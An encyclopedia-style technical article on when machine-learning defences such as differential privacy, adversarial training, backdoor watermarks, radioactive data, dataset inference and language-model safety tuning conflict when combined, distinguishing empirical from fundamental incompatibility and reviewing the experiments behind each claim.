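# Empirical and fundamental incompatibility of machine-learning defences

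## What it means for two defences to be incompatible

In machine learning, a defence is a method applied to a model's training data, training procedure or outputs that is meant to reduce one particular risk. Adversarial training, for example, makes a model harder to fool with manipulated inputs, and watermarking helps an owner show that someone else's model is a stolen copy. Researchers have mostly designed and tested defences one at a time, but a deployed model often needs several. Two defences that each work alone can fail when used together. The failure may occur only with the particular settings tested, or it may occur with every possible method.

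Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) call these two cases empirical incompatibility and fundamental incompatibility in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025). They tested 30 pairs of defences, retuned the eight that failed, and found that most of the eight still failed. They say this suggests an empirical incompatibility but "does not imply a conclusive proof or *fundamental incompatibility*". Establishing fundamental incompatibility takes theoretical analysis, which they leave to future work. They list it among the reasons why tuning may not help, along with more ordinary ones such as too narrow a search, but don't say which of their failed pairs, if any, it explains.

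### The defences and their guarantees

To say anything about "every method", one has to describe what a defence delivers without describing how it works. Call the property that a defence should deliver its guarantee. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked in this order: they stated a guarantee and then looked for a training method to reach it. Their concern was adversarial examples, inputs that differ almost imperceptibly from ordinary ones and that the model nevertheless misclassifies. They fixed a set $\mathcal{S}$ of alterations $\gamma$ that an attacker may make, such as changing each pixel by no more than a small amount, and asked for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

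$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\gamma\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\gamma, y)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer on input $x$ moves away from the true label $y$. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on one input, and the outer minimum represents training the model to reduce that loss. A value close to zero guarantees that the allowed alterations almost never fool the model. Adversarial training only approximates this guarantee. The trainer searches for a bad alteration by taking repeated small steps that raise the loss, then trains the model on the altered input. The search may miss the worst alteration, so experimenters report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack.

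Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about a training algorithm, and it makes no sense to ask whether a single finished model has it. A randomised algorithm $A$ satisfies $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $Q$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in Q]\ \le\ e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in Q]+\delta.$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, someone who inspects the trained model can learn very little about whether a given person's record was in the data. The guarantee is weaker in practice, since at $\epsilon=3$, a value common in the experiments on combined defences, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by about 20, plus an additive $\delta$.

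The usual way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) calls the standard technique for private deep learning. Ordinary training computes a gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss fastest, and steps the other way. Abadi and colleagues, in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), added two operations to each step. In the notation of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the trainer first shortens the gradient $g_t(x_i)$ of each record to a length of at most $C$, then adds Gaussian noise to the sum over the batch $B_t$:

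$$\bar g_t(x_i)=g_t(x_i)\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_t(x_i)\|_2}\Big),\qquad \tilde g_t=\frac{1}{|B_t|}\Big(\sum_{x_i\in B_t}\bar g_t(x_i)+z_t\Big),\quad z_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I).$$

Clipping limits how much any one record can change the model, and the noise hides most of the remaining influence. An accounting procedure adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Experimenters can therefore calculate $\epsilon$, but they have to measure the effectiveness of the other defences on a trained model.

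Three further defences deal with ownership. With a backdoor watermark, of which Adi and colleagues gave an early version in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), the owner trains the model to give chosen labels on a trigger set $\mathcal{D}_T$ of special inputs. The labels are arbitrary, so an unrelated model should get few of them right. The owner checks a suspect model $F$ by its watermark accuracy,

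$$\phi_{\text{WM}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_T}\mathbb{1}[\hat F(x)=y],$$

where $\hat F(x)$ is the label that the model considers most likely.

*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) protects a dataset instead of a model. It makes imperceptible changes to some training images so that any model trained on them carries a detectable mark. The test could detect the mark with high confidence ($p<10^{-4}$) when only 1% of the training data was marked. One version of the test needs only the model's outputs. It compares the loss on a clean image $x$ with the loss on its marked copy $x_\phi$, and a positive difference $L(F(x),y)-L(F(x_\phi),y)$ suggests the model was trained on the marked data.

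Dataset inference, introduced by Maini, Yaghini and Papernot in *Dataset Inference* (2021), changes neither the data nor the model. It relies on the owner knowing which records the model was trained on. A model tends to treat those records differently from new ones, particularly in how far they lie from the boundary between two predicted classes, and a stolen copy inherits this difference. The owner runs a hypothesis test on these distances and claims theft if the p-value is low enough. In their experiments, as few as 50 records gave more than 99% confidence. However, in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022), Szyller and Asokan split one image dataset in half and trained a separate model on each half, and the test declared the second model stolen although the two shared no training data.

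A backdoor is also a form of attack. An attacker who can tamper with the training data adds a pattern to some images, for instance a white patch of five by five pixels, and gives them a label of the attacker's choosing; afterwards the patch triggers that label in any image. Backdoor removal tries to undo this. Fine-tuning retrains part of the model on clean records, and pruning deletes parameters that respond differently to poisoned and clean inputs. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of patched test images that still receive the attacker's label $y_t$:

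$$\phi_{\text{ASR}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{bd}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{bd}}}\mathbb{1}[\hat F(x)=y_t].$$

Group fairness asks that a model treat demographic groups alike. It has several definitions that don't coincide. Duddu and colleagues use the equalised-odds gap, which compares people with the same true label $y$ across the two values of a sensitive attribute $S$, such as sex:

$$P(\hat Y=\hat y\mid S=0,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=\hat y\mid S=1,Y=y).$$

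Fairness in this sense is perfect when the gap is zero for every combination of $\hat y$ and $y$. The training objective of the tested method includes a penalty for this gap.

### When a combination counts as effective

Most of these defences cost some utility, meaning accuracy on the model's ordinary task, and a combination rarely leaves every measure exactly where it was. Somebody has to decide how much loss is too much. Szyller and Asokan give a definition. For each defence $M$ with measure $\phi_M$, take the difference between the defence alone and the combination,

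$$\Delta_M=\big|\phi_M(M\text{ alone})-\phi_M(\text{combination})\big|,$$

and do the same for accuracy. The combination is effective if every difference stays below its threshold. If even one exceeds it, the pair is in conflict. For dataset inference and radioactive data they set a level that the test has to reach, instead of a permitted drop.

| Measure | Szyller and Asokan declare a conflict when |
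|---|---|
| Test accuracy | it drops by more than 10 percentage points |
| Watermark accuracy | it drops by more than 30 points |
| Robust accuracy | it drops by more than 10 points |
| Dataset inference | the p-value is above $10^{-3}$ |
| Radioactive data | the loss difference is below $10^{-2}$ |

For differential privacy they regard multiplying $\epsilon$ by 1.5 as already too large a concession.

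They say that acceptable thresholds depend on the application, and their verdicts change with the threshold. When they combined adversarial training with the ownership defences, a statistical test could not confirm on two of three datasets that accuracy had stayed within 10 points. The test could confirm this at 11 points, and they declared no conflict on accuracy. Duddu and colleagues apply a stricter rule, under which a pair conflicts if any measure falls below its single-defence level on any dataset. In one pair, which combined a watermark in the training data with a watermark in the model's answers, watermark accuracy on a set of face photographs fell from 78.10% to 62.26%. They count this as a conflict, although it would pass under a 30-point allowance.

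The 30-point allowance is hard to connect to what an owner needs. Suppose a model sorts images into ten classes, the trigger set has 100 images, and a second defence lowers watermark accuracy from 97% to 40%. This counts as a conflict because the drop exceeds 30 points. Yet an unrelated model that guessed each label at random would match 40 or more of the 100 with a probability below one in a hundred trillion, so the owner could still make a strong case for ownership. The drop does destroy the margin against a thief who tries to remove the watermark, but a fixed number of percentage points is only a crude measure of that margin.

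Because losses are counted from the single-defence level, a verdict of "no conflict" means only that the second defence added little damage, and the protected model may still be poor. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Szyller and Asokan's unprotected model reached 92% accuracy, while the same architecture under DP-SGD reached 38%. Adding a watermark left accuracy at 38%, so the two defences did not conflict on accuracy.

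### Two claims and their quantifiers

With the thresholds fixed, the two kinds of incompatibility are statements of different logical form. Write $E(s)$ for "the combination trained at setting $s$ keeps every loss within its threshold", on a given model and dataset, and let $T$ be the list of settings that the experimenters tried. The empirical claim is

$$\text{for every } s\in T:\ \text{not } E(s).$$

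The claim covers only the settings in $T$, which is a finite list, and only the models and datasets used in the experiment.

For the fundamental claim, let $\mathcal{A}$ be a class of training methods and $\mathcal{P}$ a stated set of tasks. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the two guarantees, $U$ for utility, and $u$ for the lowest utility that one would accept. Then the claim is

$$\text{for every } A\in\mathcal{A}\text{ there is a task }P\in\mathcal{P}:\ \text{not}\,\big[\,G_1(A,P)\ \text{and}\ G_2(A,P)\ \text{and}\ U(A,P)\ge u\,\big].$$

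The claim is that no method in $\mathcal{A}$ delivers both guarantees at utility $u$ on every task in $\mathcal{P}$. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains a single task, the claim is stronger, because every method then fails on that same task. The class $\mathcal{A}$ can include methods that nobody has invented yet, so no list of experiments can prove the claim. One method in $\mathcal{A}$ that meets all three conditions on every task in $\mathcal{P}$ is enough to refute it.

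The utility floor $u$ is necessary because, without it, a useless model would be enough to make privacy, stability under attack and group fairness compatible. A classifier that ignores its training data and gives every input the same label is perfectly private, since no record affects it. Altering an input never changes the label, and the equalised-odds gap is zero.

In this literature, a conflict described as "theoretical" is not necessarily fundamental. Szyller and Asokan offer a "theoretical justification" for each conflict they expect, and they conclude that both a theoretical and an empirical conflict exist. Their justifications explain why two training procedures might work against each other, and they present them as conjectures to test by experiment. None of these justifications has the form of the fundamental claim above.

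### Configurations, methods and guarantees

Two defences can conflict at three levels. A conflict of *configurations* means that two methods fail together at one particular setting. A conflict of *methods* means that the same two methods, such as DP-SGD and a backdoor watermark, fail together at all settings. People often mean this when they say that two defences conflict. A conflict of *guarantees* means that no methods within a stated class deliver both properties at the required utility. If two guarantees conflict on some task, every pair of methods in the class that aims at them fails on that task at every setting. But failure at one setting does not prove that the methods conflict, and a conflict between two methods does not prove that the guarantees do.

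Two defences can conflict in one configuration without being incompatible in general. Szyller and Asokan combined adversarial training with a backdoor watermark on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With the attacker's alterations limited to a size of 0.25, robust accuracy fell from 69% to 51%, well past the 10-point threshold. When they lowered the limit to 0.1, the conflict on this dataset disappeared.

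The objection that using the lower limit is cheating is partly right. As Szyller and Asokan point out, a model trained against alterations of size 0.1 has no meaningful protection against larger ones, so an owner who needs robustness at 0.25 has gained nothing. Some settings, such as the learning rate, belong to the method, and a tuner may vary them freely. But the alteration limit and $\epsilon$ are part of the guarantee, so changing either one means testing a different pair of guarantees. Anyone who claims that two methods conflict "at all settings" therefore has to specify which settings they mean.

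On CIFAR-10 the same pair stayed in conflict at the lower limit too. Even if the pair conflicted at every setting, robustness and proof of ownership could still be compatible, because an owner can choose a different watermark. According to Duddu and colleagues, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis did this in 2023 by building the watermark out of adversarial examples with larger alterations than the adversarial training covers, and the two defences then worked together.

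Szyller and Asokan ask, at the level of methods, whether there is an effective combination of two given mechanisms. One success would show that there is, but showing that there is none would require every admissible setting to fail. They trained over 1,000 models, but no finite number of experiments can cover every setting, because the alteration limit, $\epsilon$ and the learning rate all vary continuously.

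## The view that observed conflicts come from opposed mechanisms

If two methods fail in combination and nobody can explain why, the failure may be an accident of the learning rate or the dataset. On this view, an explained failure deserves more weight because a good causal explanation gives a reason to expect the same result in the next experiment, which a finite list of experiments does not. If one method needs the trained model to have a property that the other removes, the pair should also fail at untested settings, and the same reasoning should identify other pairs that will fail.

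The best example is a backdoor watermark combined with DP-SGD, which protects privacy by suppressing the kind of learning that the watermark depends on. The trigger images come from outside the ordinary data and have arbitrary labels, so a model can learn them only by memorising them. Szyller and Asokan point out that this takes large gradients, and that DP-SGD shortens large gradients and then adds noise. The model can still learn ordinary images because thousands of them push the parameters in much the same direction, so their sum is large relative to the noise. Few other images push in the same direction as a trigger image, so its effect is more easily lost in the noise.

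### Six pairs of defences on three datasets

Szyller and Asokan presented the first systematic test of this view at the AAAI conference in 2023. They paired each of three ways of proving ownership (backdoor watermarks, radioactive data and dataset inference) with each of two methods that restrict what a model can learn (DP-SGD and adversarial training). For each of the six pairs, they first gave a reason to expect a conflict.

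They expected adversarial training to make it harder for a model to memorise triggers, much as DP-SGD does. They also suspected that the triggers would leave pockets of unusual data in which adversarial examples are easier to find. Radioactive marks are small, optimised alterations that closely resemble adversarial examples, so training a model to resist such examples should stop it from learning the marks. DP-SGD should limit the marks' influence too. Dataset inference depends on the position of the boundaries between classes, which both DP-SGD and adversarial training can move.

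The experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with a four-layer network for the two greyscale datasets and a 20-layer one for CIFAR-10. Each watermark consisted of 100 trigger images from a different dataset, with pictures of clothing for the digit classifier, digits for the clothing classifier and traffic signs for the CIFAR-10 classifier. For radacted data, 10% of the training images were marked. DP-SGD ran at $\epsilon=3$ with a clipping length of 1. Each single-defence model was trained five times, and each pair of defences ten times.

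Repeated runs allowed them to use statistical tests. For each measure, they first tested whether the combination and the single defence have the same average. If the averages differed, they ran an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference exceeds the permitted threshold unless the data contradict this, so compatibility has to be supported by evidence. The table gives the averages for the defence alone and then in combination.

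| Pair | Measure | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD and watermark | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% | Yes |
| DP-SGD and radioactive data | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 | No |
| DP-SGD and dataset inference | p-value | below $10^{-30}$ | below $10^{-30}$ | below $10^{-30}$ | No |
| Adversarial training and watermark | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 97% → 97% | Yes, because of robust accuracy |
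| | Robust accuracy | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% | |
| Adversarial training and radioactive data | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 | Yes |
| | Robust accuracy | 95% → 95% | 69% → 69% | 82% → 81% | |
| Adversarial training and dataset inference | p-value | below $10^{-30}$ | below $10^{-30}$ | below $10^{-30}$ | No |

The watermark results under DP-SGD fit the explanation best on the two greyscale datasets. The models still classified 97% and 86% of ordinary test images correctly, so training had left the main task almost untouched while suppressing the triggers. The triggers were not erased, since even 30 matches in 100 are far more than guessing would produce. On CIFAR-10, the model matched 12 in 100, no better than guessing, but it also classified only 38% of ordinary images correctly. A model that has barely learned its main task would probably fail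 on the triggers too, whatever the cause, so CIFAR-10 adds little support for the explanation.

Szyller and Asokan also trained the model on the triggers separately, outside DP-SGD, and watermark accuracy largely recovered. This supports their explanation that clipping and noise caused the drop in accuracy.

### How well the explanations predicted the results

Szyller and Asokan had reasons to expect six conflicts but found three. If their justifications had been proofs rather than conjectures, all six predictions would have held.

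An opposed mechanism predicts the direction of an effect but not its size, so counting only verdicts is a little unfair to the conjectures. DP-SGD did weaken radioactive data on all three datasets, as predicted, but the loss difference stayed far above the $10^{-2}$ needed for verification. For dataset inference, the experiment can't show even the direction of the effect. The p-values were below $10^{-30}$ with and without the second defence, so a considerable weakening could have gone unnoticed.

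The watermark combined with adversarial training is a harder case. Watermark accuracy did not fall on any dataset, although the main conjecture was that adversarial training would damage the watermark. Robust accuracy fell instead, and on two of the three datasets it fell by more than the threshold allows. This is consistent with the suspicion about pockets of unusual data, but Szyller and Asokan still call it surprising because they chose triggers that lie far from the ordinary images. They now conjecture that the trained model represents the triggers close to ordinary images. Because the triggers have random labels, a small alteration could then push an ordinary image into a wrong class.

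They also explain, after seeing the result, why radioactive data survived DP-SGD. They argue that the marks on thousands of images all push the model in a few chosen directions, so they add up as ordinary images do, whereas each trigger has to be memorised separately. This explanation is plausible and follows from how clipping works, but they had the same description of clipping when they predicted a conflict. Testing it would take another experiment, such as giving each image a mark in a different direction and checking whether DP-SGD then erases the marks.

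One might object that the networks were simply too small to learn both things at once. Szyller and Asokan argue that larger models would not help, and give a separate reason for each conflict:

- Adversarial training replaces every training image, including the marked ones, with an altered version. The radioactive marks therefore never get embedded, however large the model is.
- The models with watermarks and adversarial training already reached a low training loss and the expected accuracy, so they had enough capacity.
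- Under differential privacy, larger models use up the privacy budget faster and lose accuracy.

They trained no larger models to check this. The argument about radioactive data is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on capacity. The argument about watermarks is weaker, because a low training loss shows that a network can fit its training images, but the accuracy that fell was on new images under attack. The argument about privacy is imprecise, since the calculation of $\epsilon$ in DP-SGD does not use the number of parameters. The total noise does grow with the model, because every parameter receives its own noise term, while the clipped gradient of a record keeps a length of at most $C$. Experiments are needed to determine whether this outweighs the benefits of a larger model.

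### A rule that predicts conflicts

If opposed mechanisms cause conflicts, someone who knows how two defences work should be able to predict a conflict without training anything. Duddu and colleagues built a decision rule called Def\Con on this idea. They assumed that defences conflict either because the earlier one uses a weakness that the later one repairs, or because the later one overwrites the earlier one's changes. The user takes the defences in the order they are applied and asks up to three questions.

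1. Do both defences act at the same stage, that is, before, during or after training? If so, the verdict depends on what the later defence changes. If it changes the whole model or every training record, the rule predicts a conflict. If it changes only some records or predictions, or nothing, the rule predicts that the pair will work.
2. If the stages differ, does the earlier defence rely on something that is otherwise a security risk? A backdoor watermark does, because it is a backdoor. If the earlier defence relies on no such risk, the rule predicts that the pair will work.
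3. If it does rely on one, does the later defence reduce that risk, deliberately or as a side effect? If so, the rule predicts a conflict, and otherwise it predicts that the pair will work.

The rule predicts that pruning a trained model will conflict with a watermark placed in the training data, because the watermark is a backdoor and pruning removes backdoors. It predicts no conflict between the watermark and a fairness penalty during training, which has no known effect on backdoors. In the experiment with the fairness penalty, watermark accuracy stayed at 98.88%.

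Duddu and colleagues developed the rule on eight combinations from earlier work, six of them from Szyller and Asokan. The final version classifies seven of the eight correctly but fails to predict that radioactive data survives DP-SGD. They knew these outcomes while designing the rule, so new pairs are the real test. From the 55 possible pairs of eleven defences, they dropped seven in which both defences have the same purpose, the eight already studied, and ten in which both defences act during training. They trained models with the remaining 30 pairs on FashionMNIST and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs.

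For comparison, they used a simpler rule from earlier work, under which two defences are compatible exactly when they act at different stages. Because most pairs worked, they report balanced accuracy, the average of a rule's accuracy on working pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs.

| | Def\Con | Stage-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Working pairs recognised | 22 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| Conflicts recognised | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
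| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 36% |

Def\Con classified 27 of the 30 pairs correctly, and retuning one of the three misclassified pairs later raised Def\Con's balanced accuracy to 86%. Always predicting "compatible" would have been correct for 22 pairs, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. So the evidence that Def\Con can predict conflicts consists of five pairs.

All five combine a backdoor watermark with backdoor removal. In one of them, the owner's watermark and the attacker's backdoor were both a white patch of five by five pixels. Fine-tuning on clean FashionMNIST images reduced the attack success rate and the watermark accuracy to the same 10.18%, because the two metrics measured the same thing. The mechanisms here are opposed, but the conflict was predictable without a theory of conflicts, since a method for deleting backdoors would also delete a watermark that is a backdoor.

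None of the three conflicts that the rule missed fits the causes built into it. In one, the experimenters trained a model to resist adversarial examples and then pruned it to remove backdoors. Robust accuracy fell from 77% to 46% on FashionMNIST and from 37% to zero on UTKFace. In another, a fairness penalty made dataset inference fail, with a p-value of 0.68. The third was the pair of watermarks, one in the training data and one in the model's answers, that lost accuracy on face photographs. Duddu and colleagues speculate that pruning removes parameters that adversarial training also needs, and that the fairness penalty moves the boundaries between classes. The same idea about moving boundaries led Szyller and Asokan to expect dataset inference to fail with DP-SGD and with adversarial training, but it survived both. Duddu and colleagues don't claim that their list of causes is complete.

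The rule can also predict a conflict correctly but for the wrong reason. For example, it predicts that adversarial training will conflict with a backdoor watermark by suppressing the backdoor. In Szyller and Asokan's experiments, the watermark survived but robustness fell. An owner who trusted the rule's explanation would check the watermark, find it intact, and overlook the loss of robustness.

None of the 30 pairs met the condition under which a later defence overwrites an earlier one at the same stage, so that part of the rule went untested. Duddu and colleagues left out the ten pairs that would have met it, including adversarial training with DP-SGD and DP-SGD with a fairness penalty, because running two training procedures at once means modifying them or using a non-standard schedule.

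### What the formal appendix proves

Duddu and colleagues add a formal analysis that a reader could mistake for a theory of incompatibility. They describe a defence by its stage $S$, the type of change $C$ it makes, the risk $R$ it uses and the set $P$ of risks it protects against. The rule then becomes a function of an ordered pair of defences, with 0 for conflict and 1 for compatibility:

$$f(D_1,D_2)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S_1=S_2 \text{ and } C_1=C_2=\text{Global},\\ 0 & \text{if } S_1\neq S_2 \text{ and } R_1\in P_2,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

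Duddu and colleagues prove that $f$ gives every pair of defences exactly one verdict. This follows from the definition, since "otherwise" applies to every pair that the two conditions don't cover. A rule that answered "conflict" for every pair would also give each pair exactly one verdict, and the proofs would hold even if every prediction were wrong. As evidence that the predictions are right, Duddu and colleagues rely on the measured accuracy, and they say that the rule is not perfectly sound.

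The formula also differs from the three questions above. Under the formula, two defences at the same stage conflict only if both make global changes, whereas the questions concern only the later defence. If an owner watermarks some training records and then replaces the whole dataset with synthetic records, the questions lead to the verdict "conflict" and the formula to "compatible".

Duddu and colleagues report an empirical incompatibility. The appendix does not show that it is fundamental, and they do not claim that it does.

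### Conflicts between defences in language models

All of these results come from small image classifiers. Researchers have since built tools for wider measurement, such as *Amulet* (2025), a software library for assessing interactions among defences and risks. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding a second defence to a language model that already has one, using two defences for each of three risks.

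| Risk | Defences | How they measured the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | DPO trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones; CAT is adversarial training on altered internal representations of the prompt | Share of 404 dangerous requests that get a harmful answer |
| Leaks of memorised facts | NPO makes the unwanted answers less likely; RMU disrupts the internal activations linked to them | How much of the unwanted answers the model still predicts |
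| Stereotypes | Unbias makes the model unlearn stereotyped associations; task-vector editing counteracts a bias-related change in the parameters | Distance from an even preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences |

They used six open models from 2024 with about one to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They first trained each model on facts about fictitious authors, so that there was something to unlearn. Call this starting model $M_0$, the model after the first defence $M_1$, and the model after the second defence $M_2$. If $S$ is the risk that the first defence addresses, the share of its benefit that the second defence undoes is

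$$\text{RRR}=\frac{S(M_2)-S(M_1)}{S(M_0)-S(M_1)}.$$

An RRR of 1 means the risk has returned to its original level, and a negative value means the second defence reduced it further. Meng and colleagues count a conflict when the second defence reduces the risk it targets and RRR is positive. They tested every ordered pair of defences against different risks on every model and found conflicts in 57 of 144 cases.

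The total of 144 conflicts depends heavily on the lack of a threshold for how large a loss must be to count. It includes a case in which the second defence undid 0.04% of the first one's benefit, and only 31 cases show a loss of more than a tenth. The researchers trained each combination once, so they can't separate a small loss from random variation between training runs, and they warn against reading the total as a rate.

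Applying CAT after either debiasing method undid between 19% and 72% of the debiasing on all six models, a pattern too consistent to dismiss as noise. DPO serves the same safety aim, but it undid more than a tenth of the debiasing in only two of the twelve corresponding cases. The damage therefore seems to come from something CAT does to the model rather than from a conflict between safety and fairness, and a developer who wants a safer and less biased model has at least one other method to try.

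In other cases, the outcome depended on the order of the defences and on the model. On the smallest Llama model, applying RMU after DPO undid 31% of the gain in safety, whereas applying DPO after RMU slightly increased the gain in privacy. Applying NPO after DPO undid 70% of the safety gain on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, but on the seven-billion-parameter one it cut the rate of harmful answers from 27% to 14%.

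These results are also a rough check on the untested part of Def\Con. All six defences change the whole model after its original training. If that counts as a single stage, the rule predicts that the second defence will always overwrite the first, causing a conflict in all 144 cases. Meng and colleagues found no conflict in 87 of them, even though they counted the slightest loss as one. Changing the same parameters is evidently not enough to make two methods opposed.

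Meng and colleagues then looked inside the models for a more precise kind of opposition, in eleven cases that they selected to include different outcomes. They first found a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with the risk, by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests, for example, from the average on harmful ones. They then checked whether the first defence works partly by shifting activations along that direction. To do this they moved the activations back and saw whether the protection weakened. For each input $x$ and layer $\ell$, let $a_\ell(x)$ be the shift that the first defence caused along this direction and $b_\ell(x)$ the shift that the second defence caused. Their measure of compatibility is

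$$\text{RDC}=\frac{\sum_{\ell,x}a_\ell(x)\,b_\ell(x)}{\sum_{\ell,x}a_\ell(x)^2},$$

which is negative when the second defence, on the whole, pushes the activations back. It was negative in all eight cases in which the earlier protection had weakened and positive in the three in which it had not. When they reversed the order of two of the pairs, the sign changed along with the outcome.

The size of the opposition predicted much less than its sign. For NPO after DPO on the smaller Gemma model, the value was only −0.05, yet 70% of the protection disappeared. For CAT after NPO on the larger Qwen model, the value was −1.32, but the loss was under 5%. As in the image experiments, the mechanism predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

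Meng and colleagues tested this explanation directly on six of the conflicts by preventing the opposition and checking whether the conflict went away. When training the second defence, they added a penalty that applies only if the training pushes activations back along the direction that the first defence relied on. In all six cases, the first defence either lost none of its protection or gained some, and the second kept about 97% or more of its benefit. The 70% loss on the smaller Gemma model disappeared, as did a 53% loss from applying CAT after Unbias on the larger Qwen model.

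The experiment supports the explanation but does not exclude others, since a penalty that only kept the model close to its earlier state might also have helped. It is also evidence against treating an opposed mechanism as a permanent obstacle, because in these six cases the opposition was measurable but the second defence could reach nearly the same result without it.

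## The view that conflicts belong to particular designs

Meng and colleagues removed six conflicts by adding a penalty to the second defence's training, which changed the training method but not the aim of either defence. Results like this support the view that a conflict usually counts against the chosen methods and is weak evidence about the properties those methods are meant to provide.

One argument for the view is that there are many ways to reach the same guarantee. Duddu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. A model's owner can pursue robustness by augmenting the training data, using adversarial training, or cleaning inputs before they reach the finished model. The owner can also place a watermark in the training data, the training objective or the model's outputs. That makes nine pairs of approaches, each with many possible designs, and an experiment with adversarial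 training and a backdoor watermark tests one design of one pair.

The better argument for this view is that redesign has removed conflicts that tuning did not. But a redesign can also remove a conflict by changing what one of the defences guarantees, so better results support the view only if both original guarantees still hold.

### Training the watermark outside DP-SGD

Szyller and Asokan first tried to make the conflicting pairs of defences compatible by weakening the settings of one defence, but found no setting that helped enough without giving up much of the protection. They then changed the training procedure so that DP-SGD trained the model only on the ordinary images, while a separate optimiser without clipping or noise trained the same model on the watermark triggers. The table gives watermark accuracy.

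| Dataset | Watermark alone | DP-SGD on all images | DP-SGD on ordinary images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 36% | 97% |
| FashionMNIST | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% | 67% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within a point of its earlier value on all three datasets, and the conflict disappeared on the two greyscale ones. Szyller and Asokan still count the CIFAR-10 result as a conflict under their 30-point allowance, although 67 matches in 100 would be overwhelming evidence of ownership.

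They doubt whether the repaired models still count as differentially private, since some updates now reach the parameters without clipping or noise. They defend the repair by comparing it to pretraining a model on public data and using DP-SGD only for the private data, a similar mixture that researchers already accept. They also mention a relaxed form of differential privacy that considers only realistic datasets and attackers with limited computing power, under which the trigger set might not matter.

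Whether the repair preserves privacy depends on whose records need protection. The extra updates don't use the ordinary records, so those can keep their privacy bound, but the trigger records lose it. This harms nobody's privacy if the triggers are traffic signs from a public dataset, but if an owner made them from customers' photographs, the repair would remove protection from the images that the model memorises best. The repair therefore refutes the claim that no method can watermark a model and keep its ordinary training records private, but leaves open whether a method can also protect the trigger records.

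The same separation barely reduced the two conflicts with adversarial training. With the watermark, robust accuracy stayed at 51% on FashionMNIST and rose from 65% to 69% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69% and 82% respectively for adversarial training alone. With radioactive data, the loss difference was at most 0.004 on every dataset, below the 0.01 needed for verification.

The contrast suggests that DP-SGD weakens a watermark by acting on the trigger gradients, so keeping those gradients away from DP-SGD helps. The conflict with adversarial training seems to depend more on how the finished model behaves than on which optimiser trained it on which images.

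Radioactive data is the clearest example. Szyller and Asokan had argued that adversarial training never lets the model learn the marks. After the separation, the model did train on the unaltered marked images, and the test still failed. A likelier explanation is that the test conflicts with the robustness guarantee. The test works only if the loss on a clean image differs from the loss on its marked copy. If a robust model's loss is at most $\eta$ under every allowed alteration, and the mark is small enough to be one of them, then both losses lie between 0 and $\eta$ and differ by at most $\eta$. As robustness improves, there is therefore less to detect. Changing the optimiser would not avoid this problem, though using a different kind of mark might.

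### Moving the watermark beyond the robust region

Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2023), in *Elevating Defenses*, redesigned the watermark instead of the training procedure. They suspected that triggers from an unrelated dataset shift the boundaries between classes slightly, which hardly affects ordinary accuracy but makes adversarial examples easier to find. So they made triggers from the training images, altering them as an attacker would but by more than the adversarial training covers. On MNIST, the training covered changes of up to 0.25 per pixel and the triggers used changes of up to 0.4. On FashionMNIST, the limits were 0.15 and 0.3.

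Adversarial training gives little protection against alterations larger than those used in training. An MNIST model trained on alterations of up to 0.25 classified 93% of altered images correctly at that size, 46% at 0.3, and 0.1% at 0.4. The robustness guarantee doesn't cover images altered beyond the training limit, so an owner can use them for a watermark without violating it.

| Dataset | Measure | Adversarial training alone | With unrelated triggers | With altered training images as triggers |
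|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Robust accuracy | 92.82% | 88.39% | 92.01% |
| | Watermark accuracy | – | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | Robust accuracy | 70.95% | 57.75% | 65.84% |
| | Watermark accuracy | – | 100% | 93% |

If a loss of up to 10 points is allowed, the MNIST pair was never in conflict, so the evidence for the repair comes from FashionMNIST. There, the loss of robust accuracy fell from 13.2 points to 5.1, which is within the allowance.

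The evidence is also limited. Thakkar and colleagues give no measure of spread for these figures. When Szyller and Asokan trained the original combination ten times on FashionMNIST, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points, so an improvement of 8 points could be partly due to chance. The experiments also leave out CIFAR-10, where the conflict persisted even when Szyller and Asokan trained against smaller alterations.

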